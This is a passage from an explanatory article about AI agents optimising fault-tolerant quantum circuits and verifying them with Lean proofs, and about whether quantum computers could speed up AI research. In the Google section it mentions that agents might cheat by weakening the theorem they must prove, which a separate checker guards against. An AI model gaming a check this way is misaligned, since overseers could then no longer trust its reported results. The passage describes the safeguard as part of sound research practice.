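Some of the savings come from accepting occasional failures. In another decoder, Claude cut the reserve of temporary qubits from 665, enough for the worst case, to 19. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* reports that 19 is too few for about one input in ten thousand. An optimisation program may be able to tolerate a few bad results.

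The eight tasks were chosen partly because ordinary computers can test them. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) explains that the evaluator could check these circuits efficiently without a quantum processor. Most programs that offer a quantum advantage are impossible to test this way at full size.

Shirobokov and colleagues at Google avoided this problem by requiring proofs. A researcher writes a specification in Lean that states what a quantum program must do, leaving gaps for the program, the resources it needs and the proofs. Teams of Gemini 4 agents fill the gaps and share their results through a wiki and scheduled online conferences. Because agents might cheat by weakening the theorem they must prove, a separate checker compares every submission with the original specification.

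For one of their problems, the fusion calculation described earlier, the agents reduced the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates by a factor of 11.8. The earlier program described electrons by their momentum, so calculating the forces between them took many operations. The new one uses a quantum Fourier transform to switch to positions on a grid. It can then use the rule that no more than two electrons can occupy the same point, so it doesn't have to allow for the extreme forces of impossible arrangements. This reduces the number of steps by a factor of 12.8, although each step has 1.42 times as many T gates.

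The new program still needs 4,338 logical qubits and, judging by its total resource use, about 100 billion T gates for one run, and the full calculation takes 500 runs. QuEra's planned billion-operation machine would be about a hundred times too small for a single run. The prospects are better for the enzyme P450, for which an earlier classical calculation gave misleading energies. The agents reduced the computing resources needed for that problem by a factor of 2.5. If the program uses 1,000 to 2,000 qubits, it needs only about 200 million to 440 million T gates.

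AI has quickly become better at this work, though the tests are not directly comparable. In April 2026, *StabilizerBench* (2026) found that versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly failed to make circuits fault-tolerant, meaning that a single fault cannot spread into more errors than the code can correct. In one setup, the models had 15 attempts and 300 seconds. In November, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026), in *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, gave a language model tools and a checker that guided its search. The model found fault-tolerant circuits for every type of task they set, and they verified each circuit by testing all the relevant faults.

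If this continues, a digital superintelligence could bring large quantum computers forward by years. It would still have to wait for factories to make the parts and for experiments to run. It might also reduce the need for quantum computers by finding better classical methods for the problems they are meant to solve, as people did for FeMoco.

### Whether quantum computers could speed up AI research

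Quantum computers' help to AI would matter most if it made AI better at improving itself. To do that, quantum computers would have to speed up a step that takes much of the time or money in AI research. If a step takes a tenth of the total time, making it instantaneous speeds up the whole process by only 11 per cent.

Much of AI research is proposing ideas, writing code and interpreting results. Language models increasingly do this work, and quantum computers offer no known advantage for running them. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI progress at Anthropic, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. AI progress has therefore sped up recently without a new kind of hardware.

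Training experiments are the obvious target for quantum computers because they use so much computing power. Besides training a network directly, a quantum computer might search for the best training settings. Grover's algorithm needs about 79 rounds to search 10,000 possible settings. But each round has to carry out a complete training run in superposition, so the training must also run on the quantum computer.

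Suppose each run takes an H100 only one second, or about 10¹⁵ operations. Even if each operation needed only one Toffoli gate, and a quantum computer could run a million of these gates at once at 170 microseconds each, one run would take about two days. The 79 rounds would take five months, while a single H100 could try all 10,000 settings in under three hours.

Chip design is a more realistic possibility. Quantum simulations might identify materials for transistors or optical links that use less energy, and quantum optimisation might improve the layout of a chip. Any gain would reach AI researchers only after engineers had made the material, built it into a working chip and mass-produced it. This could make AI research cheaper over several years, but it would not let an AI improve itself rapidly.
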